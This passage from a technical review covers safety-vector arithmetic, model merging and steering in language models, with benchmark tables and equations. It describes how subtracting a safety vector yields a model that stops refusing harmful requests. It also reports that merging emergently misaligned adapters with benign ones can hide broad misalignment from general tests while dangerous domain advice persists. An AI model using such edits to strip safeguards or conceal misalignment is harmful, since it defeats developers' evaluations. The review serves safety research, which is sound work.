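In Llama 2, the weight edit removed 6.9 percentage points, steering removed 5.2, and the two together removed 13.7, slightly more than the sum. In WizardMath, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, steering did nothing alone but removed another 13.7 points after the weight edit. Steering alone and steering after the edit used different vectors, because the combined method computes its vector from the edited model. The weight edit may have made safe and harmful answers easier to tell apart in the activations.

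Discarding 90% of the harm vector was necessary in the two general chat models, where subtracting the whole vector slightly increased unsafe answers. In WizardMath, discarding that 90% made almost no difference. Hazra and colleagues did not search for the best settings, so subtracting the whole vector might have worked with another coefficient.

The safer models still answered most questions on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that a model might mistake for dangerous ones. Llama 2's refusal rate fell from 17.8% to 8.7%, while Mistral's rose slightly, from 5.2% to 5.7%. MMLU accuracy fell by 1.3 points in Llama 2 and 1.9 in Mistral, small losses that Hazra and colleagues describe as no degradation.

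### Extracting a low-rank safety component

RESTA and Safety Arithmetic were early attempts, tested on models of about 7 billion weights. Zhou and colleagues kept the safety vector but argued that it combines a change that restores refusals with one that suppresses general ability. Their method, LSSF, first presented at a conference in 2025, tries to add only the change that restores refusals.

An experiment with extra safety training supports the distinction. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They then compared the whole change with its low-rank component:

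| Model | AdvBench refusals | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Following instructions (IFEval) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 87% | 68.29 | 81.65 | 82.79 | 69.14 |
| After full safety fine-tuning | 98% | 20.03 | 35.01 | 80.97 | 69.14 |
| Only low-rank component added | 98% | 68.52 | 81.88 | 84.52 | 69.17 |

The component gave the same gain in refusals without the collapse in reasoning and instruction following. MMLU did not register the collapse at all.

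To find the component, Zhou and colleagues run the aligned model on 128 harmful questions with safe refusals. For each weight matrix $W$ they collect the inputs $X$, standardize the outputs $WX$, and use a singular value decomposition to find the output directions with the most variation. If the columns of $U_r$ are the $r$ leading directions, the repaired model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{ft}} + \alpha\,U_rU_r^\top\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

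The projection $U_rU_r^\top$ removes the part of the safety vector outside the column space of $U_r$. The full method also gives the leading directions extra weight.

The number of directions to keep varies by layer. Let $p_i$ be the share of the total squared singular values that belongs to direction $i$, and let $n$ be the number of directions. Zhou and colleagues keep enough directions to pass a threshold $\eta$:

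$$\frac{H_r}{H_n} > \eta, \qquad H_r = -\sum_{i=1}^{r} p_i\log p_i$$

Because this rule uses entropy, it may retain many minor directions in the layers where safety is most concentrated. For example, if four directions in a layer account for 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the variation, the first contributes only 18% of the entropy. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore keep all four, while a rule based directly on the shares would keep only the first.

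The practical results are nonetheless strong. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on classification tasks with some harmful examples mixed in, then tried to restore their safety:

| Model and task | Repair | Task accuracy | AdvBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, news articles | None | 86% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, news articles | RESTA | 69% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1, news articles | LSSF | 85% | 100% |
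| Qwen 2.5, news articles | None | 91% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5, news articles | RESTA | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5, news articles | LSSF | 92% | 100% |

The low-rank component had a large advantage in Llama and almost none in Qwen. The repaired Llama refused more AdvBench requests than the original, which refused 87% when Zhou and colleagues tested it. The repaired model may also have begun to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, which a test like XSTest could detect but news classification would not.

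Other recent methods change how one obtains the vector. *EnchTable* (2025) takes it from a surrogate model trained on harmful data with a constraint based on the neural tangent kernel, because plain task arithmetic is limited in stability and generalization. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, don't train a counterpart at all. They compute a refusal direction $r$ by subtracting the original model's mean activation on harmless prompts from its mean on harmful ones, then write that direction into the fine-tuned model:

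$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\,rr^\top\Pi W$$

Here $\Pi$ projects onto the output directions most active on harmful prompts. When the original matrix outputs $h$, the edited matrix outputs $h + \alpha(r^\top\Pi h)\,r$, which is activation steering with a strength that depends on the input. The edit should therefore have little effect on harmless prompts if their activations lie mostly outside those directions.

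### Subtracting the safety vector

Reversing the sign weakens refusals. With RESTA's vector and a coefficient of −1, this follows from the definition:

$$\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{unaligned}}$$

Unlike most uses of negation, applying this vector with a coefficient of −1 gives a model that a training run produced. Coefficients between −1 and 0 will probably give intermediate refusal rates. The result of subtracting the vector from a different fine-tuned model is less certain.

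The unaligned copy learned to comply from a small amount of data. This suggests that safety training mainly taught the original model when to withhold an answer and did not remove its knowledge of the subject. Seth and colleagues similarly argue that when harmless training lowers a model's refusal rate, the drop is not evidence that the model has gained hazardous knowledge.

A behavior that depends on many parts of a network can be easy to remove, because damage to any of them may disrupt it. The ease of removing safety therefore doesn't show that it occupies a small, separate part of the weights. Small edits that restore refusals are better evidence for that. LSSF needs only a low-rank component, and Safety Arithmetic works with a tenth of the harm vector's entries. Hazra and colleagues changed one fact in a Llama 2 model and then limited the subtraction to three neighboring layers. Unsafe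 answers on AdvBench still fell from 25.2% to 12.3%, below the original model's 19.8%.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, provide the main evidence against a separate safety component. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the strongest directions of the weight change from alignment training. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on math problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each new change that lay along those directions. These parts improved math more, and increased harmfulness more, than equally large parts along random directions. When they trained on a mix of math and harmful examples, removing the same directions reduced both math accuracy and harmfulness.

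These results are compatible with LSSF's repairs. Zhou and colleagues show that a change along certain directions is enough to restore refusals, while Ponkshe and colleagues show that the strongest alignment directions also matter for other things. The two groups also chose their directions differently, one from activations on harmful prompts and the other from the weight change itself. But Zhou and colleagues overstate their result when they say the safety component is isolated from general ability. Stable benchmark scores show that one edit was harmless, not that the model uses those directions only for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues also found considerable overlap between activations on harmful and useful prompts, which is a reason for caution about the method of Chhabra and colleagues.

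The training method may affect how concentrated safety is in a model's weights. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measures the similarity between the main directions of safety updates and those of the original weights, where 0 means orthogonal. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. A safety vector from a LoRA run may therefore look more separate than the safety training a developer gave the original model.

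### A model organism of harmful compliance

Researchers can use the unaligned copy, which otherwise behaves much like the original, to generate the harmful answers they need to test an output filter or a repair method. Varying the coefficient can produce milder cases. Seth and colleagues are releasing models weakened by ordinary fine-tuning so that different groups can test their repairs on the same ones.

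Such a model does what users ask when it shouldn't, but nothing in its training gives it harmful goals of its own or a reason to hide them. A safeguard that works on it could therefore still fail against a deceptive model. Because the compliant model will answer dangerous questions, researchers have to control access to it as carefully as they would control the answers.

### What refusals leave out

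"Safety vector" is arguably too broad a name for this difference, because refusing harmful questions is only one part of being aligned. A model can refuse every request in AdvBench and still flatter, mislead or discriminate.

A case from Seth and colleagues supports the objection. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, then repaired it with weight arithmetic. The model refused 91.5% of generally harmful requests before fine-tuning, 87.5% after it and 93.5% after the repair. But when prompts pushed it toward unfair lending, it cited protected attributes such as sex or religion in 66.7% of responses before fine-tuning, 95.8% after it and 91.7% after the repair. These bias figures are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that there were only 24 prompts and that the repair changed a single response. The test is small, but the repaired model clearly remained badly biased even though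 it passed an ordinary refusal test.

*HyperSafe* (2026) runs a separate network that classifies each prompt and sends harmful ones to a refusal, leaving the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged. This reduced harmful responses from between 19% and 31% to below 1%. That may be all a developer needs, but the system can score very well on refusal without any change in the model's own tendencies.

There is slight evidence that safety edits affect more than refusals. After both steps of Safety Arithmetic, Llama 2's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 45.1% to 61.5%. This could reflect greater honesty or just more cautious answers. Refusal is also hard to summarize in one number, since Seth and colleagues found that the same medical model refused 79.5% of requests on HarmBench and 22.1% on AdvBench.

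The objection is therefore right that these vectors are narrow. RESTA compares a model that refuses harmful questions with one that answers them, which gives little reason to expect improvements in fairness or candor. The harmlessness vector that Liang and colleagues built from human comparisons has a somewhat broader target, but it is also based on judgments about harm. To reduce bias and flattery as well, a developer would need other vectors and would have to add them without undoing the safety repair.

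## Merging several trait vectors and merging misaligned models

Adding several trait vectors to one model is a form of model merging, which combines the weights of several models into one model of the same size. Averaging K models fine-tuned from the same starting model is the same as adding all K vectors to that model with coefficients of 1/K. The main risk is interference, where vectors become less effective because they change the same weights or interact. Two popular methods, TIES and DARE, alter the vectors to reduce interference.

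### Summation, TIES and DARE

TIES (2023) merges vectors in three steps. It first sets the smallest changes in each vector to zero. It then gives each weight a sign, positive if the remaining positive changes outweigh the negative ones and negative otherwise. Finally, it averages only the remaining changes that have the chosen sign.

DARE ("drop and rescale", 2024) drops each weight change with probability $p$ and divides the remaining changes by $1-p$. One can then sum the resulting vectors or merge them with TIES. Bhardwaj and colleagues used DARE before adding their safety vector.

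The table shows the methods applied to two vectors of four weights each. TIES trims the smallest change in each vector, and DARE uses a drop rate of one half.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vector | 6 | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| Second vector | 4 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Plain sum | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| TIES | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| First vector after DARE | 12 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
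| Second vector after DARE | 0 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum after DARE | 12 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

Both vectors change weight 1 in the same direction, so TIES gives their average, 5, instead of their sum. They change weight 2 in opposite directions, by 6 and −4. Adding these gives 2, but TIES keeps the 6 and discards the −4. On weights 3 and 4, trimming removes the smaller change, leaving only the larger one.

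DARE's result depends on the random draw, but the average over all draws is exactly the plain sum. DARE keeps each change $\tau$ with probability $1-p$ and rescales it to $\tau/(1-p)$, so the expected value is still $\tau$. Under the first-order approximation, DARE should therefore have the same average effect on behavior as summation, and it can help systematically only through higher-order effects.

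### Five personality traits at once

Sun and colleagues merged five personality vectors at a time, one for each Big Five dimension. Choosing the high or low vector on each dimension gives 32 combinations, and they gave all five vectors the same coefficient, from 0.1 to 0.4. That made 128 models for each merging method. The table shows how well the intended strength of a trait correlated with the measured strength, averaged over the five traits:

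| Method | Llama, questionnaire | Llama, word use | Qwen, questionnaire | Qwen, word use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.575 | 0.180 | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| Sum with DARE | 0.646 | 0.304 | 0.613 | 0.242 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.103 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.282 | 0.608 | 0.248 |
| Neuron-level method | 0.429 | 0.209 | 0.327 | 0.231 |
| Prompting | 0.834 | 0.289 | 0.883 | 0.364 |

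Prompting did best on the questionnaire by a wide margin, except on openness in Llama, where the correlation was 0.536 for prompting and 0.548 for the plain sum. The prompts described the sort of person the model should be, using five adjectives per trait with "very" or "a bit" to set the strength. On word use in Llama, merging with DARE did about as well as prompting.

DARE improved on the plain sum in both models, mostly on agreeableness and neuroticism in Llama. TIES alone made no difference in Llama and made results considerably worse in Qwen. Sun and colleagues attribute DARE's benefit to reduced interference, but some of the gain may come from tuning. They picked DARE's setting from five candidates by looking at this kind of correlation, while the plain sum had no such setting to tune.

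They attribute the weak control to overlap between the vectors, whose cosine similarities all exceeded 0.3. This is plausible, but the comparison with single vectors doesn't establish it. Single vectors gave correlations above 0.9 over coefficients up to 2.0, while the merges only used coefficients up to 0.4. A narrower range lowers the correlation even if the vectors don't interfere, because the intended differences are smaller relative to the noise. Testing single vectors between 0.1 and 0.4 would distinguish between the two explanations.

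Sun and colleagues stopped at 0.4 because the models got worse at following instructions once the five coefficients summed to more than 2. The edit's length is probably not the reason. Five equally long vectors with pairwise cosines of $c$ and a coefficient of $\alpha$ add up to an edit

$$\alpha\sqrt{5+20c}$$

times as long as one vector. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$ this is about 1.7. A single personality vector at a coefficient of 2 is a longer edit, and it left instruction following intact. Unless the cosines averaged more than about 0.55, the merges did more damage with a shorter edit, so the vectors were probably interacting.

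### Merging two misaligned models

Overlap can also preserve a trait. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

The study used four publicly released adapters, which are LoRA updates stored separately from the base model. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each had one adapter that had learned bad medical advice and one that had learned risky financial advice. The study measured broad misalignment with eight general questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. It measured the narrow behavior by putting the same questions in a medical or financial context. A judge model decided which coherent answers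 were misaligned. The judge agreed well with a second judge and with one human who rated 62 answers, with a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.8 in both cases.

Let $m$ be the partner's share of the merge. The merged model is then

$$\theta_0 + (1-m)\,\tau_{\text{misaligned}} + m\,\tau_{\text{partner}}$$

Zhou and Rodolà merged each medical adapter with the financial one for the same base model, then with a benign adapter trained on an unrelated task and scaled to the same length. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained:

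| Partner's share | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

When both parents are misaligned, 100% means the merged model's misalignment equals their weighted average. When one parent is benign, 100% is the misaligned parent's original level. If misalignment fell in proportion to the benign parent's share, a share of 0.4 would leave 60%, but the actual figures were 10% and 5%.

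Simple algebra may explain both results. Suppose the medical vector is $s + u_1$ and the financial vector is $s + u_2$, where $s$ produces the broad misalignment. Their average is

$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1 + u_2)$$

which contains $s$ at full strength. An equal merge with a benign adapter contains only half of $s$, and apparently half is not enough. Earlier research that Zhou and Rodolà cite supports the idea of a common part, since it found that such models share a direction of misalignment in their activations.

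The steep decline with a benign partner also shows that not every trait fades gradually as its coefficient falls. Halving a personality vector gave an intermediate personality, but almost no broad misalignment remained when a misalignment vector was halved.

### Broad misalignment fades before the narrow behavior

Merging with a benign adapter reduced broad misalignment faster than it reduced the bad advice the model had learned directly. In the medical Qwen model, giving the benign adapter a share of 0.4 left 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the bad advice. Across four models and seven shares, the bad advice persisted significantly more than the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 cases and significantly less in none. Mathematics and retrieval adapters had the same effect on the two Llama models.

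The gap between how much broad misalignment and how much narrow behavior survived was larger for medical advice than for financial advice. When a random adapter made up a quarter of the merge, the medical Qwen model kept 38% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its narrow behavior, while the financial Qwen model kept 87% and 88%. Zhou and Rodolà had to write the financial questions themselves and regard the medical results as the primary evidence.

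They conclude that merging can make a model look safer than it is. A developer who merges a suspicious adapter with benign ones and tests the result only with general questions may find nothing wrong, even though the model still gives dangerous medical advice. Developers therefore need to test the merged model in the domains each adapter was trained on.

Zhou and Rodolà's explanation for the gap is less secure, though the practical warning doesn't depend on it. They argue that the two behaviors must be encoded differently, because one fades faster even though merging scales the whole vector by one factor. But a common behavior and a rare one can shrink by different proportions simply because one starts out more frequent. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 80% of medical questions and 30% of general ones, and merging lowers the log-odds of a bad answer by 2 in both cases. The rates fall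 to about 35% and 5.5%, so 44% of the narrow behavior survives but only 18% of the broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà checked that the gap persists when the judge's cutoffs change, but this doesn't rule out the effect of different starting rates.

Making the benign adapters the same length as the misaligned one mattered only for the retrieval adapter. At its natural length, that adapter removed both behaviors completely with a 10% share. The mathematics adapter produced the gap even at its natural length.

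### Why TIES removed the most

Zhou and Rodolà also compared merging methods on fixed pairs of adapters. With a partner's share of 0.2, these fractions of the original behavior remained:

| Method | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 55% | 70% | 44% | 69% |
| DARE | 56% | 76% | 43% | 69% |
| Trimming small changes only | 40% | 70% | 37% | 61% |
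| TIES with DARE | 39% | 59% | 33% | 49% |
| TIES | 26% | 50% | 14% | 36% |

The methods built to resolve interference destroyed the most of both behaviors. Zhou and Rodolà did not test why, but the steps of TIES are a likely cause. Summing keeps all of each weighted vector, even where the vectors conflict. TIES deletes the losing change at every conflict, as it did with the −4 in the example, and averages where the vectors agree. If broad misalignment drops steeply as its vector weakens, these deletions should greatly reduce it. Trimming, one of the three steps in TIES, did less damage alone than the full method, so much of the loss probably comes from choosing signs and averaging.

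DARE retained as much as the weighted sum, as one would expect if the two are equal on average. This result also casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that broad misalignment depends on the large entries in an adapter's weight change. That conclusion comes from a test that kept only some of the entries in a misaligned adapter's weight change, without merging the adapter with another. In Qwen, keeping the largest half preserved 88% of the broad misalignment, while keeping a random half preserved 1%.

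However, if the random half was not rescaled, keeping it is similar to halving the coefficient, and an equal merge with a benign adapter also left 1%. DARE also drops entries at random, but it scales up the rest and does not cause the same damage. The lost strength therefore seems to matter more than which entries are missing. Their claim that the narrow behavior is stored more redundantly than the broad one has the same problem, since it also comes from keeping random subsets.

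### A capability that neither parent has

In a separate experiment, Zhou and Rodolà tested whether merging two adapters could produce a capability that is weak in both. The adapters were activation oracles, which are trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One had learned to classify activations and the other to answer questions about system prompts. A third adapter, trained on both tasks together, could also extract a secret word that another model had learned to conceal. It succeeded on 23.7% of prompts, while neither of the first two exceeded 9.5%.

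No merge of the two parents came close. The results ranged from 6.2% to 12.6%. Zhou and Rodolà then looked for the combination of the parents' vectors that best reproduced the jointly trained one, by choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimize

$$\|\Delta W_{\text{joint}} - \alpha\,\Delta W_1 - \beta\,\Delta W_2\|^2$$

The best combination captured 37% of the squared length in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma-2-9B. Gradually restoring the missing part in the Qwen oracle raised its success rate almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%, but the missing part alone scored zero.

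This result covers only one capability, so it can't establish that merging never creates emergent capabilities. It does show that a merged model may lack a capability that joint training on the same two tasks would produce. If the same is true of traits, merging two trait vectors is a poor substitute for training one model on both traits.

### Whether one unsafe model spoils a merge

Developers usually merge models to combine skills, and standard tests may not register a loss of safety. Song and Zheng give a bound that explains why skills tend to survive. If two trained models are a distance $d$ apart in weight space, the loss of their average exceeds the mean of their losses by at most

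$$\frac{L\,d^2}{8}$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. Models fine-tuned from the same start are close together, so averaging them usually does little harm. But the bound applies only to the loss that someone has chosen to measure. A loss on math problems says nothing about refusals.

Hammoud and colleagues argued in 2024 that merging is dangerous. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, quote their conclusion as "one bad model spoils the bunch" and describe two findings, that a single misaligned model can dominate the safety of a merge and that a merge can be misaligned even if every parent is safe. The first concerns a trait that spreads from one parent, while the second would mean that merging itself causes the damage.

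Roy and colleagues tested several merging methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The parents were an ordinary instruction-tuned model, a version with extra safety training (the safety anchor), and specialists that were better at tasks but more toxic:

| Model or method | Toxic outputs | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 18.4% | 78.2 |
| Safety anchor | 6.1% | 74.6 |
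| Specialist 1 | 25.8% | 82.4 |
| Specialist 2 | 24.1% | 83.1 |
| Plain averaging | 22.7% | 82.0 |
| Task-vector arithmetic | 21.9% | 82.7 |
| TIES | 17.6% | 81.5 |
| SafeMerge | 11.8% | 80.9 |
| MergeAlign | 10.5% | 81.2 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 82.0 |

The four parents average 18.6% toxic outputs, so plain averaging produced a more toxic model than a proportional mixture would. The merged model was still less toxic than either specialist. This supports a weaker version of the 2024 claim, that unsafe parents have a disproportionate influence on the merged model but don't fully determine its behavior.

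The last three methods in the table use safety information. SafeMerge compares each layer's task update with the safety anchor's update, and substitutes the latter where they point in different directions. MergeAlign tunes the coefficients on synthetic safety data. AlignMerge, which Roy and colleagues propose, looks for the change $\delta$ to the instruction-tuned model that minimizes

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\|\delta-\tau_k\|_G^2 \;+\; a\,\|P\delta\|_F^2 \;+\; b\,\big[\max(0,\;A_{\min}-A)\big]^2$$

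The first term keeps $\delta$ close to the specialists' task vectors $\tau_k$. The second penalizes movement in the directions, selected by $P$, that most affect the model's answers to safety prompts. The third applies only if an alignment score $A$ falls below a minimum, such as 95% of the instruction-tuned model's score. The matrices $G$ and $F$ give more weight to directions that affect the output more.

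Because $G$ is the same for every specialist, the first term alone is smallest when $\delta$ is the ordinary weighted average of the task vectors, whatever $G$ is. The protection must therefore come from the other two terms and from larger weights $\lambda_k$ for better-aligned models. Removing the second term raised toxic outputs from 8.3% to 14.7%, and removing the third raised them to 13.9%.

Roy and colleagues report similar averages for four other model families, with 23.4% toxic outputs for plain averaging and 8.9% for AlignMerge. They also report better alignment scores for AlignMerge, but the method targets that score during merging, so the toxicity results are more convincing.

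### Mixing a little of the pretrained model back in

Safety can also suffer when a developer merges a chat model with the pretrained model it came from. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Instruction tuning had made their models badly overconfident. Merging the two versions of Gemma-3-12B in equal parts halved its calibration error on a hard multiple-choice exam and raised its accuracy from 39.8% to 44.1%.

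They tested safety with ToxiGen, where a higher score is safer:

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 60.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned model) | 86.4 | 82.8 |

Mixing in 10% of the pretrained model erased about two-thirds of the improvement in Gemma and all of it in Qwen. Gemma's instruction-following score barely changed, from 77.1% to 76.2%, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the lost improvement.

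All nine Qwen merges tested by Hu and colleagues scored below the pretrained model, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. This contradicts their claim that no merge is less safe than the pretrained model, which they use, along with the fact that the model is already public, to argue that merging adds no new risk. The differences are small and could be noise, but nothing guarantees that a merge is at least as safe as its less safe parent.

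The size of the drop also warrants caution. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 as a pretrained model and in the first three merges. This would be strange for a test of freely written text, but normal for a classification test on which the model always gives the same answer. If ToxiGen worked that way here, part of the drop reflects a change in the model's ability to label toxic statements rather than a greater tendency to write them.

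### Merging models that are all aligned

Merging harmed safety much less when every parent model was aligned. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train separate versions of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Mistral models for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and two combinations of these. It compared merging the versions with training one model on all the data.

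Their harmlessness score is the average of two tests. SaladBench measures safety. OR-Bench concerns refusals, and a higher score presumably means fewer needless ones. The honesty test checks for made-up facts. For Llama 3 the results include:

| Model | SaladBench | OR-Bench | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 53.5 |
| Trained for harmlessness only | 92.4 | 27.9 | 53.3 |
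| Best model trained on mixed data | 92.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 |
| Plain sum | 91.4 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| TIES | 89.1 | 29.1 | 54.3 |
| DARE | 91.9 | 38.8 | 57.0 |
| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 58.2 |

Their own method, RESM, breaks each layer's changes into singular directions, keeps a number of them that depends on the layer, and reduces the overlap between models. They report an average gain of 15.0% over the starting model, compared with 10.2% for the best mixture of data. Harmlessness accounts for 11.6 of those 15 points, all from OR-Bench. On SaladBench, the merged model was slightly less safe than the starting model. Calling this a large gain in harmlessness is misleading if most of it is a greater willingness to answer.

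The Mistral results are clearer. RESM raised SaladBench from 78.1 to 84.3 and OR-Bench from 74.7 to 80.3, although honesty fell by 0.7 points. Its overall gain was 3.4%, compared with 1.5% for mixed data. A plain sum raised SaladBench almost as much, to 83.9. Neither model's results support the claim that merging safe models typically produces an unsafe one.

### Why the results disagree

These studies differ on whether safe or unsafe behavior survives a merge. Distinguishing the behavior the models started with from the behavior fine-tuning added resolves much of the disagreement. Merging weakens a behavior that was added to only one parent, and the merged model behaves more like the model both parents started from.

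Zhou and Rodolà started from aligned chat models that an adapter had made misaligned, so merging with a benign partner restored good behavior. Hu and colleagues started from a pretrained model and added safety training, and merging in a small share of the pretrained model was enough to undo much of that training. Yang and colleagues started from an aligned model with no unsafe additions, so merging had little to undo.

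Roy and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. Both specialists were more toxic than the instruction-tuned model. If training eroded safety in similar ways in both, averaging would preserve the erosion, as it preserved the misalignment shared by the medical and financial adapters. That could explain why averaging did worse than a proportional mixture, but nobody has checked whether the specialists' vectors share a component that erodes safety.

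The results for TIES are consistent with a method that weakens every addition, whether harmful or beneficial. TIES weakened bad behavior in Zhou and Rodolà's merges, and in the experiment by Roy and colleagues it brought toxicity close to that of the instruction-tuned model. In Yang and colleagues' Llama merges, where the additions were improvements, it lost most of the benefit. Such a method will look safe when the additions are harmful and the starting model is aligned, but it would be a bad choice for adding a safety vector to an unsafe model.

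The relative length of the vectors probably matters too. Zhou and Rodolà gave the misaligned and benign adapters equal lengths in most of their tests, unlike in real merges. A misaligned model with a much longer task vector than its partners could dominate an average, as claimed in 2024. A long vector from a well-aligned model could also dominate, which may be why the retrieval adapter removed all misalignment at a share of 10%.

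## Weight edits computed without a fine-tuned model

Most of the vectors described so far required at least one training run, but Chhabra and colleagues computed their refusal edit from a difference in activations. Other researchers have developed this idea for behavioral traits, either by converting a steering vector into a weight change or by examining the weights themselves to choose the change. The conversion works only to the extent that a weight change can reproduce the effect of adding the vector to the activations.

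### What an edit to one layer can and cannot do

Suppose a layer turns its input $x$ into the output $Wx$, and activation steering adds a vector $s$ to that output. A weight edit $\Delta W$ has the same effect if

$$(W+\Delta W)x = Wx + s, \qquad\text{which requires}\qquad \Delta W\,x = s$$

For a single input this is easy. The smallest edit that works is

$$\Delta W = \frac{s\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

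This matrix has rank one, meaning that it is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. For a different input $x'$, the same edit adds

$$\Delta W\,x' = \frac{x\cdot x'}{\|x\|^2}\,s$$

The added vector is still a multiple of $s$, but its size and sign depend on the dot product of $x'$ and $x$. It doubles if $x' = 2x$, is zero if $x'$ is perpendicular to $x$, and reverses if $x' = -x$.

A weight edit acts like steering with a strength that depends on the input. It can't add the same nonzero $s$ for every input, because a matrix maps $-x$ to the negative of its output for $x$. A bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output, could add $s$ exactly, but the layers of Llama models have no biases. The varying strength helps if the inputs on which the trait matters resemble one another and other inputs don't resemble them. Otherwise, the edit may steer some inputs in the wrong direction.

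One can still look for the best compromise over many inputs. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, did this to make a model follow an instruction that is no longer in its prompt. For each token, some rank-one edit reproduces the instruction's effect exactly, but the edit differs from token to token, so they chose the one matrix with the smallest total squared error. If the aim is to add the same $s$ everywhere, their formula reduces to

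$$\Delta W = s\,q^\top, \qquad q = C^{-1}\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the mean input and $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$. A similar calculation shows that the best fixed vector to add is the mean of the activation differences, which justifies the usual way of computing a steering vector.

The compromise worked better on some tasks than others. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, Mazzawi and colleagues replaced an instruction to paraphrase toxic sentences politely with a weight edit. The edited model's paraphrases had a toxicity of 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original model with the instruction, but they were less similar in meaning to the reference paraphrases. When the instruction was to name a country's capital, accuracy was 79.0% with the instruction and 47.6% with the edit.

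### The first-order equivalence

A transformer layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position in the text separately and isn't linear. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared the effects of steering and weight updates on the kind of MLP used in Llama, Gemma and Qwen:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h)\odot W_u h$$

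Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If steering shifts the input by a small $\Delta h$, the output changes by approximately

$$W_d\big[\phi'(W_g h)\odot W_u h\odot W_g\Delta h \;+\; \phi(W_g h)\odot W_u\Delta h\big]$$

If small weight updates change the three matrices instead, the output changes by approximately

$$\Delta W_d\,m + W_d\big[\phi'(W_g h)\odot W_u h\odot \Delta W_g h \;+\; \phi(W_g h)\odot \Delta W_u h\big]$$

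The bracketed parts are equal if $W_g\Delta h = \Delta W_g h$ and $W_u\Delta h = \Delta W_u h$. The extra term $\Delta W_d\,m$ comes from the last matrix. Steering before the MLP has no matching term, but steering after the MLP can supply it directly. Adila and colleagues recommend steering later still, after the model adds the MLP's output to its input. They found that the MLP's output had only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the whole layer's, so steering the MLP alone misses changes that fine-tuning makes elsewhere, such as in attention.

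The equivalence is a first-order approximation, so it holds only for small edits. It may fail when researchers choose trait edits for their strong effect, as Perin and colleagues did.

The equivalence also requires $\Delta h$ to vary with $h$, because $\Delta W_g h$ does. The steering that Adila and colleagues trained satisfies this, since it computes the shift from the current activation. On average, its accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of that of full fine-tuning, while training 0.04% as many parameters. A fixed steering vector adds the same shift to every activation, so these results don't show that it can replace a weight edit.

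Even flexible steering can't do everything that a weight update can, and the reverse is also true. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that outputs $x + F(x)$. Updating the weights after $F$ changes only the second term, while linear steering after the addition rescales both together. Suppose that $x$ is a single number, and that $F(x)$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

| Edit | Formula | Output at x = −1 | Output at x = 1 |
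|---|---|---|---|
| None | x + F(x) | −1 | 2 |
| Weight update | x + 2F(x) | −1 | 3 |
| Steering | 2(x + F(x)) | −2 | 4 |
| Both | 2(x + 0·F(x)) | −2 | 2 |

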